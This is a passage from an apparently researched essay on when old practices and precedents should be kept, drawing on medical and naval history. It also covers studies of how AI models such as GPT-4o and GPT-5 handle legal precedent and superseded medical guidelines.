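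Untreated maize is again only part of the explanation. Clay, Schmick and Troesken argue in *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* (2017) that cotton had crowded out local food. Their evidence comes from the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton. After it arrived in a county, farmers grew less cotton and more food, and pellagra rates fell, even though nobody had gone back to treating maize with ash. Adding niacin to flour and other grain products later helped end the disease.

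In both cases, people had two safeguards, the processing and a varied diet, and either could prevent much of the harm. A trial of untreated maize on farms with plenty of milk and meat would have shown no harm. An advisor that tests removing a practice should therefore ask what else is protecting people during the test, and whether that protection would last through a bad year.

### The Royal Navy's lemons and limes

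James Lind, a naval surgeon, showed in a small trial in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy. The navy took decades to act on this. The blog Idle Words (2010) quotes the order of 1799 that gave sailors on foreign service a daily ounce of lemon juice after two weeks at sea. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, but hardly any a few years after the order.

In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Many doctors thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, and limes are at least as acidic as lemons. People had also often called the lemon ration "lime juice", which added to the confusion. But limes contain much less vitamin C than lemons, and nobody had yet discovered vitamin C. Steamships had shortened voyages, so most crews reached fresh food before they developed scurvy, even with the weaker juice.

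Scurvy broke out badly on George Nares's Arctic expedition of 1875–76, although the crews had taken lime juice. According to Freeze Frame, a historical archive on polar exploration, an official committee blamed the sledging parties for leaving the juice behind. Nares rejected this, and diaries show that the sledgers took some. Freeze Frame attributes the failure to the juice, which had lost most of its vitamin C during processing in large copper pans.

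By 1900 some doctors doubted that lime juice had ever worked against scurvy. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in a medical journal, asks whether the ration is a "mere fetich". It reports experiments in which Frederick Jackson and Vaughan Harley fed monkeys tinned meat. Monkeys that ate meat from a newly opened tin stayed well, while those given meat from a tin left open for days developed what looked like scurvy. The article favours the theory that tainted food causes scurvy, and attributes much of the disease's disappearance to better sanitation and shorter voyages.

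These critics were right about the juice of their own day, but they wrongly assumed it was the same remedy the navy had adopted in 1799. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London tested lime and lemon juice on animals. They found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was almost useless. The same year, Alice Henderson Smith went through the naval records and showed that the earlier "lime juice" had mostly been lemon.

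The change of fruit cannot be the whole explanation either. Naval squadrons searching for John Franklin's lost Arctic expedition around 1850 also had many cases of scurvy, although they still carried lemon juice, which had been weakened in preparation. Fresh limes might have protected Nares's men. But shorter voyages do not explain the original success, because scurvy nearly vanished during the Napoleonic Wars, when sailing ships spent months on blockade.

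The navy kept the daily ration but changed the ingredient that made it work, without ever deciding to abandon the remedy. An AI advisor reading the navy's files would find a century of entries for "lime juice" and could easily treat them as a record of a single remedy.

### Laying babies on their fronts

For much of the second half of the twentieth century, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock, who wrote the best-known of these books, argued in the 1950s that a baby on its back might choke on vomit or flatten its head by always turning to the same side.

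*Infant Sleeping Position and the Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) combined studies comparing the sleeping positions of babies who died suddenly with those of healthy babies. In the combined results up to 1970, the odds of sudden death were already about 2.9 times as high for babies sleeping on their fronts as for those on their backs. Most official advice changed only between the late 1980s and 1992. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

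This estimate benefits from hindsight. A careful doctor could have doubted the 1970 figure at the time, because it rested on two studies and its margin of error ran from 1.15 to 7.47. Researchers had also compared the two groups of babies on many other points, so some differences would have appeared by chance.

Doctors did not need to be sure that back sleeping prevented sudden infant death before recommending it, because putting a baby to sleep on its back does no harm unless it makes choking more likely. Nobody had good evidence that it did, and choking deaths did not rise after parents switched. In the United States, the recorded rate of sudden infant death fell by more than half within about ten years of the new advice, though some of the later decline probably reflects changes in how coroners classified deaths.

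Putting babies to sleep on their fronts had been dangerous all along, and no change in conditions between 1950 and 1990 had made the advice wrong. A doctor who asked why the practice existed, as Chesterton recommends, would have received a sensible but mistaken answer.

### Standard treatments that failed their trials

A *medical reversal* occurs when a better study shows that an established treatment is no better than doing less, or than what doctors did before. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) looked for such cases in every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 363 tested an established practice.

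| Result for the established practice | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 146 | 40% |
| Confirmed | 138 | 38% |
| Unclear | 79 | 22% |

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) later searched more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals. That is about 13% of all the trials, many of which tested new treatments, so the figure is not comparable with the earlier percentage and does not show that standard practice had become more reliable.

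Intensive control of blood sugar in critically ill patients is a typical reversal. Many intensive care units adopted it after a promising 2001 trial in Belgium. In the NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009 with about 6,100 patients, 27.5% of those under intensive control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% under looser control. Niven and colleagues (2015) examined records from American intensive care units and found that doctors had taken up the practice slowly after the first trial and hardly reduced it after the second.

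The 40% failure rate among tested practices can't be applied to standard medical practice as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer a surprising result. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 standard practices fail, and that researchers test 60% of the failing ones but only 10% of the others. They will test 150 practices and find that 60 fail, which is again 40%, although the true rate is 10%. Nobody knows how much more likely failing practices are to be tested, but if they were only twice as likely, a 40% result would imply a true rate of 25%.

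A reversal is also a weaker finding than it may seem, because many of the treatments were merely no better than a cheaper option and a single trial can be wrong.

The figures are even weaker evidence about practices that have lasted for centuries. Doctors had used intensive blood sugar control for eight years when NICE-SUGAR contradicted it, and they had adopted it because of a trial and a plausible mechanism. It had not gone through anything like the selection over time that the argument from survival requires. The reversal studies are better evidence about how much to trust fairly recent expert consensus, which also makes up much of an institution's rule book.

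### Droplets, distance and COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization posted a message that began "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It advised people to keep a metre apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces. The advice followed a long-standing rule in infection control that most respiratory diseases spread through droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. Health authorities usually treated any particle larger than five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as one of these droplets.

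The physics of the rule was wrong. In still air, a particle five micrometres across takes about half an hour to fall from head height, while one of 100 micrometres takes a few seconds. In *How did we get here* (2021), Randall, Ewing and colleagues traced the mistake to tuberculosis research. Particles smaller than about five micrometres reach the deep lung, and later writers seem to have confused that threshold with the size at which particles stop floating. William Wells, who studied the question in the 1930s, had put the floating threshold near 100 micrometres.

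Jimenez and colleagues (2022) describe the influence of Charles Chapin, an American health official who argued in 1910 that close contact spread most infections. He wanted people to stop fearing bad air so that they would take hygiene seriously. His view became the default, and later researchers had to meet a high standard of proof before others accepted that a disease was airborne.

The distance rule also seemed to work. Infected people breathe out both large and small particles, and both are most concentrated nearby, so keeping one's distance helps under either theory. Each success of the rule therefore looked like support for the droplet theory. But the two theories imply different precautions for ventilation, masks and long stays in a shared room. In March 2020, 53 of the 61 people at a choir practice in Washington State became confirmed or probable cases of COVID-19 after two and a half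 hours in the same hall.

In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19. The WHO acknowledged the possibility that month, described spread through the air more clearly in April 2021, and used the word "airborne" on its public information page in December 2021. It did not replace the old division between droplets and aerosols until 2024.

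Defenders of the early caution had some evidence. Klompas, Baker and Rhee (2020) pointed out that the virus spread much less readily than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, and that many people living with a patient never caught it. In a trial that Loeb and colleagues published in 2022, 10.5% of health workers wearing medical masks became infected, compared with 9.3% of those wearing close-fitting respirators. The trial was too small to show whether respirators had a worthwhile benefit or none. Respirators were also scarce in early 2020, which may have influenced the advice. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths the delay caused.

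### The cases compared

The table treats manioc and maize separately because their histories differ.

| Case | Did anyone know the reason? | Had conditions changed? | How people found the error | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balinese schedules | Farmers largely did, officials did not | Yes: new rice, fertiliser and insecticides | Failed harvests, then fieldwork and simulation | About 10 years |
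| Manioc processing | Partly: cooks knew the roots could poison | Yes: drought, hunger and trade | Surveys of paralysed patients | Still incomplete |
| Maize processing | Not the nutritional reason | Yes: new regions and narrower diets | Comparing inmates with staff | About 200 years in Europe, over 30 in the US |
| Naval lemon juice | No, many credited the acid | Yes: new fruit, new processing, faster ships | Arctic outbreaks, then animal experiments | About 50 years |
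| Front sleeping | A stated reason, which was mistaken | No | Comparing babies who died with healthy ones | About 20 years after the first good evidence |
| Reversed treatments | Usually a plausible mechanism | Mostly no | Randomised trials | Varies, often years after the trial |
| Droplet rule | A stated reason, partly mistaken | A new virus, but the same physics | Outbreak investigations and physics | 21 months for the main advice, 4 years for the definitions |

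Someone could have given a reason for nearly every practice that people kept too long. But most of these practices were wrong from the start, so they are poor examples of rules that fast change made obsolete. The old contract rule that Holmes attacked is a much better example.

Change did more damage in the cases on the other side of the table. Drought, new crops and faster ships either removed a practice's protection or hid its loss. How quickly people fixed the problem seems to have depended mainly on how visible the harm was. Balinese farmers could see a ruined harvest within a season, but a sailor on a short voyage or a baby who slept safely on its front gave nobody a reason to look for harm.

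### Why famous cases give no rate

People remember these stories because each makes a point, so the stories don't show how often dropping an old practice does harm. Suppose institutions drop 1,000 old practices, and 20 of the changes do serious harm. If historians write about half of the harmful changes and only one of the 980 harmless ones, then 10 of the 11 published cases are disasters, although the true rate is 2%. Indonesia's new rice varieties also helped the country become self-sufficient in rice by the mid-1980s, but people rarely cite that as an example of discarding an inherited practice. Stories about practices that people kept too long are selected in the same way.

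Whether a practice counts as "discarded" or "kept" depends on where the story begins. In Hong Kong, where families traditionally laid babies on their backs, doctors reported in the 1980s that sudden infant death was rare. Dutch parents had also commonly laid babies on their backs until experts recommended front sleeping around 1970, so for them the harm began when they gave up an older custom. Chapin's rule about close contact likewise displaced an older belief in fresh air and open windows. The navy's failure could count as a practice kept too long, since sailors went on drinking the ration for decades after it had stopped working.

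The cases can show that a kind of error is possible and how it happens, but we can't tell from three examples on each side which error is more common. An AI advisor that cites Bali or front sleeping to support its recommendation has only illustrated it, and could have found an equally vivid example for the opposite advice.

The reversal studies come closer to measuring how often inherited practices hold up, because they count confirmed practices as well as contradicted ones. But their results depend on which practices researchers chose to test. A hospital could avoid that problem by picking rules at random from its own rule book, testing each one, and recording every result. It could also list every rule it drops and check the relevant incidents a year later. Neither method would detect a harm that occurs once in fifty years, but after a few dozen rules the hospital would have its own base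 rate for more common harms.

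## How AI systems treat legal precedent

Precedent can bind most judges even when they disagree with it, whereas a hospital's managers can drop its double-check rule whenever they choose. Courts do sometimes abandon their own precedents, and they publish their reasons, so researchers can compare how AI systems and courts treat past decisions. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions surveys in which a majority of federal judges report using AI tools in some capacity.

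### When courts follow a precedent and when they overrule it

A higher court's decision binds the courts below it. A decision from another legal system, or from a court of equal rank, is usually only persuasive, which means a judge may choose whether to follow it. Judges often do, and *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) explains why. The earlier court's reasoning gives the judge information that does not come from either side's lawyers. Consistent decisions also support the legitimacy of the courts and are fairer to the people who have to obey the law.

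The US Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. When deciding whether to do so, it usually considers how well the earlier court reasoned, whether judges can apply the rule in practice, and whether later decisions have undermined it. It may also ask whether the facts behind the rule have changed and how far people have relied on it. The Court has no formula for weighing these factors, and the justices often disagree about how much each should count.

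Changed facts and reliance were both at issue in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018). In 1992 the Supreme Court had confirmed that a state could make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. Fewer than 2% of Americans then had internet access. By 2018 about 89% did, and estimates of states' annual tax losses had risen from at most $3 billion to between $8 billion and $33 billion. The Court overruled the rule by five votes to four, partly because of these changes and partly because the majority thought the rule had been wrong from the start. It gave little weight to the reliance of sellers who had used the rule to avoid collecting tax, and it noted that South Dakota's law exempted small sellers and did not apply to past sales.

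Chief Justice Roberts agreed that the old rule was wrong but voted to keep it because online trade had grown up around it and he wanted Congress to make any change. The majority and the dissent drew opposite conclusions from the growth of online shopping. Rapid change can weaken the case for a precedent while increasing the number of people its removal would disrupt.

South Dakota's own supreme court had ruled against the state the year before, because only the US Supreme Court could overrule its own precedent. An AI system standing in for a state judge should also have ruled against the state, however strong the evidence of change. An AI advisor to the state's lawyers should have told them that the precedent was now open to challenge.

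### GPT-4o and a war crimes appeal

Law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and to a group of law students.

The case was an appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The appeal judge had to decide whether the prosecution also needed to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Everyone received the facts, both sides' arguments, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision.

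Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the description of the defendant. The precedent held either that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, or that it was necessary, which favoured reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four resulting versions of the case. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so they gave it summaries.

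The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences between groups that the study reports.

| Who decided | Precedent favours upholding | Precedent favours reversing | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

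GPT-4o and the students tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on their decisions. The judges were much harder on the unrepentant defendant. They also upheld the conviction more often when the precedent weighed against doing so, but with only 31 judges, this may well be chance.

Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o's behaviour as formalism, which means deciding by the stated rule alone, whatever the consequences or sympathies in the case. That description fits the model's indifference to sympathy better than its use of precedent. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, but when the precedent favoured reversal, it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the precedent was persuasive, not binding. But they suspect a bias towards upholding, because appeal courts uphold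 most decisions and a model trained on legal texts may pick up that pattern. An AI advisor with the same bias would tend to favour whatever decision is already in place, and it could cite precedent each time.

The researchers then tried to make the model decide more like the judges. When they asked it how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, its answer was 17 or 18 in every version of the case. When they told it to consider sympathy, its decisions still did not depend on the defendant's character, but they stopped depending on the precedent.

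Another attempt used five fictional judges from a well-known article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. The researchers chose the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding the conviction. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would reverse the conviction and that one would not reach a decision. But when told to decide the case by each judge's philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. Under legal realism, which lets a judge depart from the formal law for moral or practical reasons, it gave moral and practical reasons for upholding the conviction. An institution that asks an AI advisor to "consider the policy arguments" may likewise get the same recommendation with a new justification.

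Later models mostly behaved the same way. In 12 of 14 further runs with different models and settings, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro responded to precedent and ignored sympathy. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the precedent at one randomness setting and tended to do the opposite at another.

Posner does not conclude that the models judge better than people. Unlike the students, experienced judges departed from the formal law, and in a 2026 lecture he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran think the models may have absorbed the "official story" of law, in which judges only apply rules, because judges describe their work that way in their written opinions. None of the judges in the experiment mentioned sympathy in their explanations, although it seems to have influenced them, so a model trained on such explanations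 would not learn about that influence from them.

The comparison with students is suggestive, but it does not show which decisions were better. Students may follow precedent because they lack the experience to know when to depart from it, or because they have not yet picked up bad habits.

### GPT-5 and the damages cap

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeats an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann about a car accident, because an appeal about war crimes is unlike a judge's ordinary work. In the case, a woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies.

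The answer depends on where the case is heard:

- Wyoming has a fixed rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened.
- South Dakota has a looser standard, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived at the time.

They also varied which state the accident happened in and which state the friends lived in, and whether the injured woman or the driver was more sympathetic. This produced eight versions. Sixty-one federal judges each decided one version, and GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

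| Who decided | Correct under Wyoming's rule | Correct under South Dakota's standard | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Federal judges | 77% (10 of 13) | 46% (22 of 48) | 52% |

Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 92% of its runs. GPT-4.1 seems to have chosen the friends' home state whatever the law required, so it scored 100% in South Dakota and 0% in Wyoming. A high score on one kind of case can therefore come from a fixed preference that happens to match the law.

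Of the judges' 29 departures from the expected answer, 26 came under South Dakota's standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that all of these were errors. Under that standard, judges consider several connections, including the place of the injury and the place where the parties' relationship is centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. GPT-5 applied the standard the same way 100 times, but if the law permits that judge's choice, this shows consistency on a question that may have more than one acceptable answer.

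Some judges may also have wanted to avoid an unjust result. Only 31% applied the cap, whereas 46% would have done so if all had given the expected answers. Two of the three judges who departed from Wyoming's rule avoided the cap by invoking a public policy exception.

But discretion does not justify all of the departures. In 14 of the 26 departures under South Dakota's standard, the judge considered where the friends lived after the accident, but the legal test is where they lived when it happened. If the other 12 were all legitimate uses of discretion, the judges' overall score would rise from 52% to 72%, still well below GPT-5's. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

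GPT-4o, the older model, made 21 mistakes in 200 runs of this case. Twelve involved the same error about dates, and seven of the 21 mistaken opinions mentioned that Nebraska has no cap. GPT-5 made no such mistakes and showed no tendency to avoid applying the cap. This case does not clearly show whether newer models will respond to a rule's consequences when the law allows them to.

### Why adding a precedent can change little

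A third study seems to contradict the finding that precedent influences the models. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice. Adding precedents influenced the human participants but had little effect on the models.

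GPT-4o took part in both this study and the war crimes experiment, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. The tasks probably matter more. In the war crimes appeal, the parties disagreed about what the law required, and the precedent settled that question, so replacing it with the opposite precedent changed the best reading of the law. Katz and Zamir's cases already had a rule, and the question was whether to apply it strictly.

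Suppose a model enforces a rule in 95% of cases without any precedent, while people enforce it in 60%. A precedent that supports strict enforcement can raise the model's rate by at most 5 percentage points, but it can raise the people's rate by up to 40. A small effect is therefore what one would expect from a model that already follows the law. A precedent for making an exception would be a harder test, because a model that gives precedent real weight should then enforce the rule less often. If models ignored these precedents too, they would be following the text of rules much more than the decisions that interpret them.

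The two research teams did get different results when they changed the prompts. Katz and Zamir found that asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalistic. Posner and Saran tried both prompts with GPT-4o and saw no effect of sympathy. A party's hardship may stand out more in a short case than in a long file of legal documents, particularly when the model sees only summaries of parts of that file.

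Katz and Zamir's main finding was that models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. This is more worrying for an AI advisor, because a manager who asks whether a past decision *requires* the hospital to refuse a request may get a firm yes, while one who asks whether refusing would be *fair* may get a firm no. Neither manager would learn how much the precedent should count against the hardship. The models' answers also varied much less than people's, so asking the same question several times would not reveal the problem.

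Models that show this kind of formalism may still recognise what a rule is for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025) reports five experiments on judging whether someone had broken a rule. At least some models responded to the rule's purpose as well as its wording, much as people did. Chesterton's reformer needs that skill, but must also decide whether the purpose still justifies the rule. That is harder than identifying a violation, and a model that identifies violations well might never attempt it.

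### Finding out whether a precedent still stands

Before an advisor weighs a precedent, it needs to know whether a later court has overruled it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this with 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In each pair, the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words long, and faced three tasks:

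1. Name every case that this decision overruled.
2. Say whether this decision overruled a particular earlier case. The right answer was always yes.
3. Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one. The right answer was always no, since a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the first task, with 73%, and GPT-5 scored 71%. Some wrong answers named only one of several overruled cases, some named a case that the opinion only mentioned, and a few named a case that did not appear in the opinion. GPT-5 scored highest on the second task, with 75%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42%. Both models scored 100% on the third task.

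The low score on the second task makes Gemini 2.5 Pro look worse than it was, because the models could also answer "unknown".

| Answer on the second task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (correct) | 178 | 100 |
| Unknown | 3 | 131 |
| No (wrong) | 55 | 5 |
| Share correct when the model gave a definite answer | 76% | 95% |

A lawyer who is told that a case's status is "unknown" will look it up, but one who is confidently told that it has not been overruled may rely on a precedent that no longer holds. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the safer advisor, though it left more than half the work undone.

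GPT-5's score on the first task also fell sharply with the age of the overruling decision. The model was right on 82% of decisions from 1954 or later, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to training on mostly modern legal texts, which would leave a model less familiar with old vocabulary and citation styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 75% to 65%, so old language does not affect every model equally. The oldest group has only 17 cases, of which GPT-5 got 6 right and Gemini 11. The practical harm is probably smaller than the figures suggest, because few lawyers today would cite a case that the Court overruled before 1882.

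The researchers excluded cases in which a court criticised or narrowed a precedent without overruling it, to keep the right answers clear. Such cases are common, but a model that treated every criticised precedent as overruled would lose no points on the second task. Both leading models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

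Lawyers use citators, databases that record how later courts have treated each decision. Giving an AI advisor access to one is a simpler remedy than building a better model, because the advisor can look up whether a case has been overruled instead of inferring it from a long opinion. Hospitals and most other institutions have no equivalent, so their AI advisors must work out from minutes and memos whether an old decision is still in force.

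### Testing the response to changed conditions

A citator shows when a court has overruled a precedent, but not when changed conditions mean that a court should reconsider one. The experiments with judges varied the precedent, the legal rule or the sympathy a party deserved, but not the conditions in which the precedent arose. GPT-5's perfect score therefore does not show whether it can judge when a precedent is outdated.

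Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, reported an informal trial in which its writers asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide two constitutional cases, one about abortion and the other about race in university admissions. When the writers did not specify a method of interpretation, both systems followed existing precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. The Supreme Court had ruled the opposite way in both cases, but many lawyers think it was wrong, so its decisions cannot settle whether the systems answered correctly. Two famous and politically charged cases also cannot show whether the systems weighed the grounds for overruling precedent or defaulted to the law as it stood.

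A proper test would keep the precedent fixed and change the facts around it. Researchers could invent a case like *Wayfair*, so that the model cannot recall the outcome, and write one version where remote sales are still rare and another where they make up a large part of the economy. They could separately vary how many businesses have planned around the rule. The model's role also matters, as the history of *Wayfair* shows.

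| Role given to the model | Conditions unchanged | Conditions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in a lower court | Follow the precedent | Follow it, and point out the change |
| Judge in the court that set the precedent | Follow it, unless there is another strong ground for overruling | Weigh the change against reliance |
| Advisor to someone the rule harms | Warn that a challenge will probably fail | Explain why a challenge might succeed |

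A model that simply defers to precedent would give the same advice in both columns. A model that discounts anything old would overrule precedent even in the lower court, which has no authority to do so. Each version would need more than the 25 runs that Posner and Saran used. If a change in conditions raised the share of runs in which the model overrules precedent from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 100 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

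The car accident case unintentionally contains a small test of this kind. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap as unconstitutional. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the old file and asked whether Kansas had a cap, it said yes each time. That was right for the experiment, because they wanted the model to use the law in the file, but it would be years out of date for a lawyer with a client in Kansas. Researchers could give an AI advisor the same file, say that the client's accident happened last month, and see whether it warns the lawyer that the cap is gone.

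## How AI systems treat superseded medical guidance

Medical guidelines let researchers test directly whether an AI system accounts for changes in official advice. Professional societies publish dated guidelines on a condition and later issue new versions, leaving a clearer record of changes than most court rulings or hospital rules have. Researchers can compare two versions, write a question whose answer changed, and see whether a model gives the current advice or *superseded guidance*, which is official advice that a later version has replaced or changed.

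*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korea. In 2022 the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity defined adult obesity as a body mass index (BMI) of 25 or more. Its 2024 guideline also includes waist size or body fat, and any harm the fat is doing. A 45-year-old woman with a BMI of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver is not obese under the 2022 criteria but is obese under the 2024 criteria.

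Better trials have overturned many standard treatments, so the newest guidance is not always the best medicine. These tests therefore measure whether a model's answers match the latest official advice, not whether that advice is right.

### When the model has the new guideline in front of it

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, built a test called ChronoEvo from 1,709 changes in medical recommendations. The changes come from 308 pairs of older and newer guideline versions. Models face each one under three conditions:

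- With full evidence, the model receives the earlier recommendation, its year, and passages from the updated guideline.
- With only the prior advice, it receives the earlier recommendation and nothing from the update.
- With the book closed, it receives only the clinical topic.

The main results come from the full-evidence condition, where a model does not need to recall the new advice. GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it reflected the change at all, whether it agreed with current guidance, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change.

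Suppose a hospital revises its heparin policy so that adults no longer need a second reading of the drug label, but children still do. An advisor that tells a nurse "the second reading is no longer required" has recognised the change without fully incorporating it, and its advice is wrong on a children's ward.

The table shows 7 of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Agreed with current guidance | Included the whole change |
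|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it still left out part of the change in about 20% of cases where it had recognised that something was different. Larger models did somewhat better on all three measures, but the gap between recognising a change and including all of it was almost as wide for the large Qwen model as for the small one. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, did about as well as general models of similar size.

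### Most of the errors are omissions

Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in more detail. It failed to include the whole change in 41.5% of its answers, but it kept outdated advice in only 5.9% and combined incompatible parts of the old and new versions in 4.5%. Together, these two faults account for at most about a quarter of the incomplete answers. More often, the model dropped a condition, misstated how strong the recommendation was, or gave the wrong group of patients.

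The model did best when a guideline withdrew a recommendation without replacing it, fully incorporating 72.0% of those changes. It did worst when a guideline replaced one recommendation with another, recognising 94.5% of those changes but fully incorporating only 41.1%. These figures cover just 75 removals and 73 replacements, and the differences across all 12 types of change could be due to chance. Removals and replacements were the only two types whose results still differed significantly from each other after correction for multiple comparisons.

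The model kept outdated advice most often when a guideline revised an existing recommendation. It did so in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of the advice had changed, 10.6% where the advice now covered more patients, and 9.2% where it covered fewer, compared with 3.0% for entirely new recommendations. Similar wording does not seem to explain the difference, because the model was not significantly more likely to keep old content when the two versions shared more words.

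The researchers then told the model explicitly to put the updated evidence ahead of the earlier advice.

| Qwen3-4B's answers | Ordinary instructions | Told to put the update first |
|---|---|---|
| Kept outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixed old and new | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Agreed with current guidance | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Included the whole change | 58.5% | 59.3% |

Telling an AI advisor to give old advice less weight is worth doing because it reduced the errors it targeted. But it barely changed the more common problem, incomplete use of the new advice (last row).

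Some omissions are harmless. Two surgeons reviewed 300 of the model's answers, a sample that overrepresented some types of change, and judged 144 incomplete. Of those 144, 61 were clinically wrong, but the other 83 still agreed with current guidance.

The test may also have encouraged omissions. It called for a direct and concise recommendation, and Qwen3-4B ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The longer the new recommendation was, the less likely the model was to include all of it. A hospital could test whether its advisor leaves out less when asked to list every condition in the new policy before giving a recommendation.

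GPT-5 also extracted and checked the changes that make up the test, which could have biased the results. But GPT-5.6 Sol regraded every Qwen3-4B answer and found nearly the same gap between recognition and full incorporation, 31 points instead of 32. The surgeons found a larger gap than GPT-5 did in the answers they both graded.

### Old advice in the training data

When a model has no guideline to read, its answer depends on what it learned in training. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) looked for outdated knowledge in models using reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. They turned 16,501 reviews into a set of questions called MedRevQA. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of these questions more than once, and its conclusion had changed on 512 of them, about a third. Those 512 form a second set, MedChangeQA.

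One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted better studies before deciding. By 2019 they thought the drugs might help, though perhaps only a little.

Eight models had to classify the evidence for each claim as supporting it, refuting it or insufficient. They gave the outdated answer between 32% and 41% of the time, while picking one of the three answers at random would match it 33% of the time. Most of the outdated verdicts were "insufficient" or "supported", with "insufficient" the most common, so a model that chose "insufficient" out of caution would also look out of date. The models' explanations are better evidence that they relied on superseded guidance, because in them the models often cited old reviews, some a decade old.

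Vladika and colleagues suggest that older findings are more common in training data because people have had longer to repeat them. OLMo 2's training text is public, so they searched it for the titles of the reviews. Older reviews generally appeared more often than newer ones.

Suppose that every year 100 web pages repeat whatever a guideline currently recommends. A version in force from 2013 through 2022 accumulates 1,000 pages. The version that replaces it in 2023 has 200 by the end of 2024, so the training data for a model built then would contain five old pages for every new one. Most of the old pages carry no warning that the advice has changed.

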